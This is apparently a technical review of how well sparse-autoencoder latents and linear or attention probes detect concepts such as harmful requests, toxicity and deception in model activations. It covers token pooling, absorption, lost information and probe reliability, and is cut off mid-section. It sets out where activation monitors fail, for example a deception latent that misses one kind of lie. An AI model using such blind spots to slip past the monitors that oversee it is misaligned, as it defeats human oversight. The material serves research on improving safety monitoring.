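Suppose each activation has two numbers, and harmfulness is the first minus the second. A harmful prompt has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (2, 2), and a harmless one has (0, 0) and (2, 2). Taking the maximum of each number across tokens gives (2, 2) for both prompts, so no classifier using only these maxima can tell them apart. A probe on the last token fails too, since both prompts end in (2, 2). A latent with encoder direction (1, −1) has values of 1 and 0 on the harmful prompt's tokens and 0 on both of the harmless prompt's tokens, so its maximum separates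 the prompts.

The latent wins even though its direction is no better than one a linear probe could learn. A probe with weights (1, −1) would do equally well if it scored each token before combining them. An attention probe can do this with two learned vectors, q and v:

score = Σₜ αₜ (v·hₜ),  αₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ).

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, and αₜ is its weight in the probe. With v = (1, −1) and q = (3, −3), the first token of the harmful prompt gets a weight of 0.95. The harmful prompt then scores 0.95 and the harmless one scores 0.

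Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much pooling over tokens affects comparisons between SAE probes and baselines. When both sides read only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could take maxima over all tokens and the baseline still read only the last one, they won on 19.6%. Their win rate fell to 8.7% when the baselines also included an attention probe and each side could choose between its pooled and last-token versions.

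Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from reading more tokens. Some of it may be real, since 8.7% is still above 2.2%, but the counts are small. The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, though 46 is only a guess, because the paper mentions a random sample of 60.

Pooling can have a large effect on linear classifiers even without an autoencoder. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, detected concepts with linear classifiers in a Llama 3.2 model that reads both images and text. They scored them with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged examples that are truly positive) and recall R (the share of positive examples that get flagged):

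F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

On COCO, a photograph dataset, F1 was 0.36 using the last token, 0.67 using the mean over tokens and 0.83 using only the most strongly activated tokens. On GoEmotions, a text dataset, F1 rose from 0.21 with the last token to 0.45 with the most strongly activated tokens. Differences of this size could easily create or hide a gap between a linear probe and an SAE probe.

Pooling matters less if the model has already gathered the information at one token, as Smith and colleagues suspect it does for harmful requests. The choice of token is therefore probably not why SAE probes did worse in their experiment.

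### Results that favour the dictionary

Three later studies also found advantages for SAE probes. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI compared the two methods in GPT-4o, using an autoencoder with 512,000 latents. They tested classifiers for harassment and violence on 2,610 passages labelled by experts, and others for wrong answers to factual questions and for positive film reviews.

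An SAE probe using the maxima of 1,000 latents beat a last-token linear probe on most of these tasks. For harassment, even ten latents were competitive when training data was plentiful. On film reviews, however, the SAE probe did worse when data was scarce. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the last token holds most of the information about sentiment and that the other tokens mainly add noise. When they read the latents at the last token only, before applying the sparsity rule, the SAE probe was competitive with the linear one.

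For both harassment and violence, Tillman and Mossing tested how well probes transferred from English to other languages and between single messages and longer conversations. In two of these four tests, SAE probes generalised worse than last-token linear probes that did equally well on familiar data.

Tillman and Mossing prefer prompted probing, which needs no autoencoder. The model reads the passage followed by a question, such as whether it contains violence, and a linear probe reads the last token before the answer. This method generally needed the fewest examples, matched the SAE probes when data was plentiful and generalised better. Combining it with an autoencoder added little. The disadvantage is that the model has to process each passage again. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes over ordinary linear probes for monitors that can only use activations the model has already computed.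 But their linear baselines used the last token or maxima of the raw activations, so an attention probe might have removed the advantage here too.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, trained classifiers on every latent in the dictionary. Using Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope autoencoders, they summed each latent's activations over all tokens in a text and recorded a 1 if the sum was above 1 and a 0 otherwise. They then fitted a logistic regression to all of these values, between 16,000 and 131,000 per text. Their tasks included detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages.

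For toxic text, classifiers using the whole SAE dictionary had an F1 of 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.80–0.85 for those using raw activations and 0.75–0.80 for those using a small selection of latents. SAE classifiers also generally beat raw-activation classifiers at predicting whether the chat-tuned 9B model would answer a factual question correctly. Classifiers using the 2B model's latents predicted this nearly as well as those using the 9B model's own latents.

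The raw baseline again used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used a summary of the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried converting latents to zeros and ones, but this did not help significantly. The ranking within the study by Gallifant and colleagues is also uncertain. When they averaged over tests that included transfer between languages, the small selections of latents had a higher mean F1 than the whole dictionary, which had the highest peak scores but varied more. Training on English and testing on other languages lowered F1 by 15–20%.

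Even if a classifier trained on all the latents in the dictionary clearly outperformed a linear probe on raw activations, that would be little reason to call any one latent "the toxicity latent". With 131,000 inputs, the classifier also has many more weights than the linear probe, so it lacks the low capacity that was supposed to make SAE probes generalise well.

The most favourable result comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which describes a system for finding personal data in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Rakuten went on to deploy the method, but Goodfire is an interpretability company reporting on its own method, so an independent replication would be valuable.

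In this system, Llama 3.1 8B reads each message, and a classifier labels every token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or none of these. To protect users' privacy, Goodfire trained its classifiers only on synthetic messages. The final test used real English and Japanese messages, which varied more in format and length.

On the real messages, SAE probes had higher recall than activation probes or attention probes, and their performance dropped much less when moving from synthetic data. Goodfire tried several attention-probe designs and a wide range of settings, so this comparison answers the main objection to the earlier favourable results. A smaller language model fine-tuned for the task matched the SAE probes when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat them when covering half was enough.

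These classifiers were nonlinear, however. Goodfire used a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) for the latents and boosted decision trees for the raw activations, because each worked best with its input. It also tested a random forest on the raw activations for comparison. The result therefore shows that latents can be good inputs for a flexible classifier, but not that a single latent's direction matches a concept.

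Goodfire also reports an F1 of 96% for the SAE probe, compared with 51% for prompting the same Llama model to find the personal data. This comparison does not measure the SAE probe's advantage over an ordinary probe.

The table shows which tokens each side could read in the comparisons where this differed or was in dispute.

| Study | SAE probe | Raw baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken, Marcus and colleagues | Maxima over all tokens | Maxima of raw numbers over all tokens | SAE slightly better |
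| Kantamneni and colleagues | Last token | Last token | SAE wins on 2.2% of datasets |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Maxima over all tokens | Last token | SAE wins on 19.6% |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Last token or maxima | Last token or attention probe | SAE wins on 8.7% |
| Tillman and Mossing | Maxima over all tokens | Last token | SAE better on most tasks |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Sums over all tokens | Last token | SAE better on most tasks |
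| Goodfire | Each token separately | Each token separately, or attention probe | SAE better on real messages |

Differences in token access could explain most of the favourable results, but not Goodfire's. The company suggests four reasons its result differs from earlier work. The shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger than in other studies. Its autoencoder was fairly small, with 32,768 latents, which may have kept it from splitting concepts into narrow pieces. The task required a label for each token, and much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support.

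Language seems to matter. On data like the training data, SAE probes beat activation probes in Japanese and in mixed text but lost in English. (The separate Japanese test used a different Llama model and autoencoder, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.) But unfamiliar languages can't be the whole explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues included translated prompts in their shifted datasets, and Tillman and Mossing tested non-English passages, but neither study found a general SAE advantage there. Dictionary size is also a doubtful explanation, because Kantamneni and colleagues found that width had little effect, although they measured it on familiar data. The larger shift and the token-level labels are more plausible explanations, and testing both on public data would take fairly little effort.

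All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so the gaps could be larger or smaller in current models.

### One latent or all of them

An SAE probe that performs well might rely on one excellent latent or on thousands of mediocre ones. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured both extremes on the same data in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*. Boltz-1 is an open model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Its trunk processes the sequence, and its diffusion module then generates the atoms' positions.

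Each amino acid in a protein belongs to a helix, a strand or a coil, and standard software can determine which from the structure, so the team had a complete set of labels. They trained separate autoencoders, each with 2,048 latents, on the activations of the trunk and the diffusion module.

| F1 at the trunk's output | Helix | Strand |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Best single latent | 0.73 | 0.51 |

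In the trunk, a probe on all the latents recovered about 97% of the linear probe's F1. If that average holds for strands, such a probe would score about 0.80 on them, compared with 0.51 for the best single latent. The dictionary contains nearly all the information that a linear probe can use, but no single latent carries it. In the diffusion module, the probe on all the latents recovered only about 82%, so the autoencoder itself seems to lose some of the information there.

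The single-latent scores may be too high, since Jedryszek and colleagues warn that picking the best of many latents can inflate scores for rare concepts. But the dictionary of 2,048 latents is small compared with those used for language models, and a larger one might contain a better strand latent.

The range is similar in language models. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, the latent for Italian places had an AUC of 0.989, but the one they chose for grammatical correctness had an AUC of only 0.76. A test on a few simple concepts could therefore make single latents look almost as good as probes.

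Labels can distort scores even more than the choice of classifier. Jedryszek and colleagues also scored their probes against SwissProt, a database that records only features with experimental evidence and leaves most of a protein unlabelled. The helix probe's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.41 on almost the same activations. About 90% of the apparent false positives were helices that the database did not list. Incomplete labels make both probes and latents look worse than they are, so F1 scores from different datasets are hard to compare.

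The same study compared the directions as steering vectors by adding each one to the trunk's output and measuring how the predicted structure changed. At the reported dose, the probe's helix direction raised the share of helix by 0.039 more than a random vector of the same size, and its coil direction raised the share of coil by 0.061. The best coil latent had no such effect, so probes beat single latents at steering as well as at classification, at least for coils.

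But a probe's accuracy did not predict whether adding its direction would steer the model. The strand probe identified strands in held-out proteins with an F1 of 0.78, yet adding its direction left the share of strand unchanged (a change of −0.001). Adding it at twelve earlier layers did not help either. Jedryszek and colleagues suspect that strands depend on which amino acids pair up. Boltz-1 stores information about pairs in a separate set of activations, which their edits could not reach.

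## Why a sparse autoencoder can miss a concept

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for why their SAE probes did worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar harmful requests, and they guess that a mix of them is right. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case a few latents would not be enough even in a perfect dictionary. The dictionary might also lack a direction that the concept needs, have latents that match the relevant concepts badly, or represent accidental cues in the data just as well as the concept. A researcher can test for each of these dictionary faults separately.

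### Lost information

An autoencoder splits each activation h into the rebuilt activation ĥ and an error e = h − ĥ. The score of a linear probe splits in the same way:

w·h = w·ĥ + w·e (plus the constant b).

If most of the concept's signal is in e, a probe on ĥ can't read it.

The training objective can favour leaving a concept out. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length a to a fraction p of the activations in the training text, perpendicular to everything else in them. Each time a latent for this concept fires, it removes a² from the squared error, and an L0 penalty adds λ. On average, the latent lowers the loss by

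p(a² − λ).

A latent for the concept lowers the loss only if a² is larger than λ, however common the concept is. Even then, the dictionary has a limited number of latents, so a rare concept may not get one. The formula doesn't take into account whether the model uses the concept or whether anyone wants to monitor it. If harmfulness accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, a dictionary that omits it can still reconstruct the other 99%, while a probe trained on labels may detect it perfectly.

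One way to test for this fault is to train a probe on ĥ instead of h. When Smith and colleagues did this, the drop in performance was very small on familiar prompts and much larger on unfamiliar ones. Their post calls the probe on ĥ "significantly worse" in its summary, which fits the unfamiliar prompts, and "slightly worse" in its discussion, which fits the familiar ones. The difference may be because familiar prompts contain many cues, so a probe can replace a lost cue with another, but fewer of these substitutes work on unfamiliar prompts.

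Fine-tuning the autoencoder on conversations recovered only about a fifth of the loss on unfamiliar prompts, and the loss on familiar prompts rose slightly, from 0.0018 to 0.0024. Fine-tuning therefore did much more to improve the best single latent than to increase the total information in the dictionary.

A researcher can also apply the original probe to the reconstruction ĥ without retraining it, which tests whether ĥ preserves the probe's direction. Training a probe on the error e tests whether the autoencoder left out information about the concept. A good score on e doesn't prove that ĥ lacks the concept, because both can carry some of the signal.

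A larger dictionary may not solve the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues showed autoencoders have an irreducible error component. A lower reconstruction error is also weak evidence that a dictionary has kept the right information. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, says that newer designs have lowered this error at a given sparsity, but that the error may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

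### A latent narrower than its label

A dictionary can also contain a latent that seems to match a concept but covers only part of it. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one.

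A likely reason is that the phrase appears mostly in English in the autoencoder's training text. One latent for "living room, in English" then reconstructs the activation as accurately as separate latents for the room and the language would, with fewer latents active. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) lists this kind of merging among the known failures of autoencoders and calls it feature composition.

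Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAE probes cope badly with unfamiliar data because some of their latents pick up accidental cues in the training sentences. They took three tasks on which SAE probes had this problem and selected eight latents for each by mean difference. One language model described the latents, and another ranked them by how relevant the descriptions were to the task, with instructions to put latents that looked spurious at the bottom. The researchers then trained probes on the top latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight. If spurious latents were to blame, probes using only the top-ranked latents should do better on the unfamiliar data than probes using all eight.

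They did on two of the tasks, "living room" and one on logical entailment, but only slightly. The third task was to say whether a historical figure was a politician. The paper's main text says that pruning "increases" the AUC on this task by 0.077, but then concludes that the task needs all eight latents. The appendix and the caption of the relevant figure both say that pruning failed on this task, so "increases" is almost certainly a mistake for "decreases".

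Accidental cues therefore explain little of the drop. The scores of some individual "living room" latents show why pruning could not do much:

| Description of the latent (shortened) | Rank for relevance | AUC, English | AUC, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor locations, times of day | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Computing and engineering terms | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
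| Laboratory equipment | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The computing latent looks like an accidental cue, since it did well in English but worse than guessing in French. But removing it leaves a probe that depends on the living-room latent, which doesn't work in French either. The laboratory latent, which ranked last, had the highest French score of the eight. Kantamneni and colleagues did not investigate why, but they suspect either a poor description or an accidental cue in the test set.

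Marks doubts that restricting a probe to a few latents is a good test of a dictionary, but considers experiments like this one fairer because a person (or here a language model) chooses which latents to keep based on their meaning. By that standard, the result is a modest success on two tasks and a failure on one.

To test whether a latent is too narrow, a researcher can change the wording, language or format of the positive examples while keeping the concept, and check whether the latent still fires. If a linear probe trained on the same examples keeps working but the latent stops firing, the activations contain the information and the latent covers only part of it.

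### Absorption

The living-room latent stopped working when the language changed. Absorption is harder to notice because the latent fails on isolated examples within the data it normally handles. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, discovered it with a deliberately simple concept, the first letter of a word. Most of their experiments used Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope autoencoders, and went as follows:

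1. They gave the model a prompt with a few solved examples, such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, followed by a new word such as "dog". The model should answer D.
2. They stored the activation at the new word and trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 26 letters, keeping 20% of the words for testing.
3. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine with the probe. Usually one latent stood out clearly, or at most a couple.
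4. They looked for words whose first letter the probe detected while the matching latent stayed at zero.
5. For such words, they set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how the model's answer changed. The measure was the model's score for the right letter minus its average score for the other 25.

This experiment counts it as an error when a latent fails to fire on a letter that the probe detects. The probe is a reasonable reference here because the spelling determines the correct label, and the model's own answer shows that it can identify the letter. When both match the probe, a latent that doesn't fire is wrong. For most concepts, a probe is a more questionable reference, since it can detect something that the model doesn't use. Harmful intent, for example, has no equally firm label, so a latent that doesn't match the probe may reflect a slightly different definition.

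None of the Gemma Scope latents matched the probes' average F1. The best latent for S in one of the autoencoders had an F1 of 0.81 and fired on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fired on that word instead. Its cosine with the S probe was 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the first latent would be expected to, so it added about as much of the S direction to the rebuilt activation as the first latent would have.

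Zeroing the "short" latent changed the model's answer far more than zeroing any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S probe's direction from this latent and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The "short" latent therefore represented the initial S in place of the S latent for this one word, which they call absorption.

#### Why sparsity leads to absorption

Absorption happens when one concept implies another. The word "short" starts with S, so "starts with S" is the parent concept and "short" is the child. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial activations made from four perpendicular directions of length 1, one for each concept. The parent was present in 25% of the activations and each of the other three concepts in 5%. When all four occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer concepts,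 the child, occurred only with the parent, the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's decoder direction came to include the parent's.

A short calculation shows why. Let f₀ be the parent's direction and f₁ the child's, so that an activation with both is f₀ + f₁. A faithful dictionary rebuilds it with two latents, each with a value of 1. An absorbing dictionary uses one latent with the decoder direction (f₀ + f₁)/√2, which also has length 1, and a value of √2. Both are exact. Averaged over all activations, and leaving out the two unrelated concepts:

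| | Faithful | Absorbing |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents (L0) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Sum of latent values (L1) | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Share of the parent's cases on which its latent fires | 100% | 80% |

The absorbing dictionary has a lower loss under either penalty, however small λ is. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of hierarchy. A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty, but absorption still helps it by freeing one of its K active slots for another latent.

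In this example, the parent latent can have the encoder direction f₀ − f₁, which gives 1 when the parent occurs alone and 0 when the child is also present. Its decoder direction is still f₀. A researcher who compares the decoder with the parent's true direction will find a cosine of 1 and may conclude that the latent is perfect, although it misses a fifth of the parent's occurrences. The latent's AUC is 0.9 because those occurrences tie at zero with the negatives, while a probe along f₀ has an AUC of 1.

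An SAE probe that also includes the child's latent recovers the missing cases, but only if the probe's training data contains such cases. Suppose a dictionary has a general latent for harmful requests and a separate one that has absorbed harmful requests written as role play. If the labelled prompts include no role play, the mean-difference rule will not select the second latent, and the SAE probe will miss harmful role-play requests in testing that a linear probe along the common direction would catch. This could explain part of the drop that Smith and colleagues saw with new jailbreaks.

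Absorption is a particular concern for safety monitoring, because the exceptions look arbitrary and reading a few dozen top passages will not reveal them. A latent for deception could fire on nearly every lie a researcher tries but stay at zero on one kind. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption may make latents inherently unreliable classifiers.

#### Measuring absorption and splitting

Feature splitting is the more familiar problem and is easier to spot. In one autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for the letter L, one for words starting with a capital L and one for words starting with a lowercase l. They consider such a split harmless for many purposes because both latents are easy to find. To detect splitting, they add latents to an SAE probe one at a time and look for a jump in F1. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives 0.03 as the threshold for a meaningful jump.

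Absorption needs a stricter test. The version in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) first trains SAE probes with up to ten latents to find a letter's main latents. It then counts a word as fully absorbed if

- all of the main latents are practically at zero (below 10⁻⁸),
- another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's projection onto the probe direction, and
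- this latent's direction has a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe.

A companion score, mean fractional absorption, covers partial cases, where the main latents fire but account for too little of the projection. Both scores rely on the probe, so a probe that has learned an accidental cue would produce false cases of absorption. This risk is small for first letters but considerable for concepts such as deception.

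Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their tests covered only one family of concepts, first letters, but parent and child concepts are common. For example, a threat is a kind of hostile statement, and a request for malware is a kind of harmful request.

### Training text and unreliable names

The fraction p in the formula for a latent's value refers to the text used to train the autoencoder. Jailbreaks and requests to a chatbot are rare in ordinary web text, so a dictionary trained on such text benefits little from having latents for them. This probably explains why fine-tuning on conversations helped Smith and colleagues. The fine-tuning closed only half of the gap to the linear probe, so unsuitable training text can't have been the only cause.

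Sometimes the dictionary does contain a good latent and the name hides it. Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o describe the best latent for each of their datasets, and several descriptions did not fit:

| Task | AUC of the latent | Automatic description (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the place in the United Kingdom? | 0.98 | Professional roles, locations and organizations |
| Is the headline clickbait? | 0.97 | Events, activities or items in particular settings |
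| Did a person or a chatbot write the text? | 0.82 | Statistical or numerical data |

A researcher who searched the descriptions for "clickbait" would find nothing and might conclude that the dictionary lacks the concept. The "statistical data" latent has a different problem, because it fires mostly on full stops and other punctuation, so its description is wrong and it doesn't detect chatbot authorship either. It did well because the chatbot's texts in this dataset more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space.

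Smith and colleagues found a similar case in their own data, where one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Such a latent could separate the two sets because only the harmless one contained questions. Researchers therefore can't use a high AUC to confirm a latent's label unless they also check what else differs between the two classes.

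Average interpretability scores do not show whether the names given to a dictionary's latents are reliable. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case, a dictionary in which almost every latent detects one specific pair of words and the few remaining latents copy the activation. The average score would be excellent, even though the few latents responsible for the reconstruction have no meaning. They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it fires. This matters in practice because latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens often seem uninterpretable.

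Klotz and colleagues check names more directly, in autoencoders trained on image models. They first match groups of latents to attributes that people have annotated, such as a striped belly on a bird. They then create pairs of images that differ in one attribute only, and test whether the group responds. For an attribute that the second image adds, the response is

δ = (1 if any latent in the group fires on the second image, else 0) − (the same for the first image).

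An average δ near 1 means that the latents respond to the attribute itself, while latents that only track the background would average near 0. The matches are also compared with those from an untrained autoencoder, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a match by chance. A similar test for language models could use pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the request is harmful, although such pairs are hard to write.

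### How much the remedies help

The simplest remedy is to change the autoencoder's sparsity or width. Chanin and colleagues found that this only exchanges one kind of error for another, and that no setting removed absorption. When few latents were active per token, the first-letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many right ones. Increasing the number of active latents reduced the misses but made the first-letter latents fire on more wrong words. The average F1 was highest with about 25 to 50 active latents in the model's first 13 layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, but the best number varied by letter.

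A larger dictionary can make the problem worse. In the image models that Klotz and colleagues studied, adding latents improved the match with human annotations but often worsened responses to the paired images. Moderate sizes gave the best balance. This fits the idea that a large dictionary has more narrow latents that can absorb parts of general ones, but whether the same trade-off occurs in language models is an open question.

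Matryoshka autoencoders address absorption more directly. A small group of latents has to reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary. In the parent and child example, suppose the smallest group contains only the parent's latent, and its error counts as much as the full dictionary's. When both concepts are present, the small group leaves a squared error of 1 if the parent's latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Both are present in 5% of activations, so absorption now adds 0.05 to the average error and saves 0.05λ in L0 penalty. Absorption therefore lowers the loss only if λ is above 1, and by the earlier formula, giving the parent a latent would then not lower the loss at all.

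Smith and colleagues, otherwise pessimistic about autoencoders, wrote that the Matryoshka design seems to have made "substantial strides" on absorption and composition, though they gave no figures. Kantamneni and colleagues compared it with older designs and found no clear improvement in classification. But their main comparison used probes with 16 latents, which can already include some of the latents that have absorbed a concept, so reducing absorption may have made little difference. Comparing single latents on concepts with known child concepts would test the design better.

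Smith and colleagues tried a remedy for latents that fire too often. If ωᵢ is the fraction of tokens on which latent i fires, the ordinary L0 penalty is λ times the sum of all ωᵢ. They replaced it with

λ Σᵢ ωᵢ(1 + ωᵢ/ω₀).

With ω₀ = 0.1, the penalty triples for a latent that fires on 20% of tokens but rises by only 1% for one that fires on 0.1%. This change removed most of the very frequent latents, with slightly worse reconstruction and a neutral to positive effect on interpretability. But a latent for a general concept has to fire often, so the change could encourage absorption by adding to the pressure to keep that latent at zero.

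Several newer proposals change what the autoencoder learns. *Tree SAE* builds a hierarchy of concepts into the dictionary, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* compares units that cover a subspace with the usual single directions. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues attribute splitting and absorption to training that treats each activation separately, so nothing ensures that a concept activates the same latents across samples. They add a loss term that encourages this consistency. A lower absorption score would help anyone who reads individual latents. But to show that a new design also closes the gap to linear probes, its developers would have to test it on tasks like Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, including the unfamiliar data.

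## Why a probe can find a concept the model does not use

A linear probe with a near-perfect AUC may be detecting something that the model computes but does not use, or something that only correlates with the concept in the training data. In either case, a dictionary without a matching latent may not be missing anything the model uses. The comparisons so far overlook this because they treat the probe as the reference and count a latent as faulty if it misses what the probe detects.

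### What it takes to represent something

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science. A model's activations represent a property if they meet all three:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

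A good probe score establishes only the information condition. If Z is the label and H measures uncertainty in bits, the information that the activations carry about the label is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L,

where L is the probe's average cross-entropy loss on test data. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about harmfulness. Nothing in this calculation depends on what the model's later layers do.

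To test for use, Harding proposes an intervention that reduces the information about the property and leaves the activation otherwise unchanged. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information. The first requirement is hard to meet because nobody knows how the later layers read the property, so she asks for an intervention that makes every plausible probe for it less certain. The second is hard because one activation carries many properties. To fill in the verb in "The man with the children … at us", a model may need both the number of each noun and the structure of the sentence. If an edit aimed at number also damages structure, a wrong verb doesn't show which of them the model was using.

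Misrepresentation matters for explaining mistakes. In one of Harding's examples, a model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation need not be among the criteria for representation, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for beliefs. With probes, the dispute is usually over whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

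### Control tasks

Even the information condition needs care, because a flexible probe can learn a task from its labels with little help from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary the same random tag every time it occurs, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising them. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

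| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's 0.1-point advantage on real tags could easily come from memorising. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

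*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task doesn't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for such a task only memorises each word's tag, so the task mainly measures how well a probe can memorise.

Later work on larger models adapts the control to a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning recover the answer when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B beat this control,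 by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama and 0.263 on Qwen. A researcher with a harmfulness probe could likewise shuffle labels among prompts with the same source and format.

High selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation encodes the target property than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. A random-label control can detect memorisation, but it can't detect that a probe relies on another pattern in the activations that happens to accompany the concept. For example, if only the harmless prompts end in question marks, a probe that detects question marks will do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so its selectivity will be high.

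### Removing a concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use directly. They trained linear probes for six grammatical and semantic properties on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They then removed each property from the activation that BERT uses to predict a word:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project the activations so that this probe can no longer read anything from them.
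3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe beats guessing the most common class.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows four of the properties.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word prediction: original | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92% (32%) | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
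| Named entities | 94% (86%) | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

At this point in the model, BERT clearly depends on parts of speech. Probes also detected phrase boundaries well above chance, but removing the information about them made word prediction slightly better. BERT therefore encodes phrase boundaries at this point without using them.

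This conclusion holds for one layer and one task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. The table also covers only words that BERT could see. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as it was trained to do, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. So BERT may use phrase ends a little. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with importance (0.085), but six points are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

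The removal procedure also removes information other than the property. For labels of grammatical relations, it removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was enough to cut word-prediction accuracy to 12%. The earlier two-dimensional example shows why this happens. Removing the probe's direction left harmfulness readable with an AUC of 0.71, so the procedure would also remove the only other direction, and formality with it. Removing the pattern f would have erased harmfulness in one step and kept the second number, which depends only on formality. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) recommends more precise methods of this kind. Its rerun of the original procedure gave similar results overall, though the numbers differed somewhat.

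Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe is likely to rely partly on other features, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. When it does, removing the probe's direction to erase the concept will miss part of the concept and damage other features.

For example, an activation might have two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and the second is 1 for alarming wording and −1 for calm wording. The first number alone classifies every prompt correctly. If the two numbers agree on 90% of the training prompts, logistic regression with a penalty of 0.05‖w‖² gives weights of about (1.36, 0.69). The probe classifies every training prompt correctly, but it gives alarming wording about half as much weight as harmfulness. If new prompts have much calmer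 wording, with a second number of −3, a harmful one scores 1.36 − 2.07 = −0.71 and the probe classifies it as harmless.

### Accidental cues

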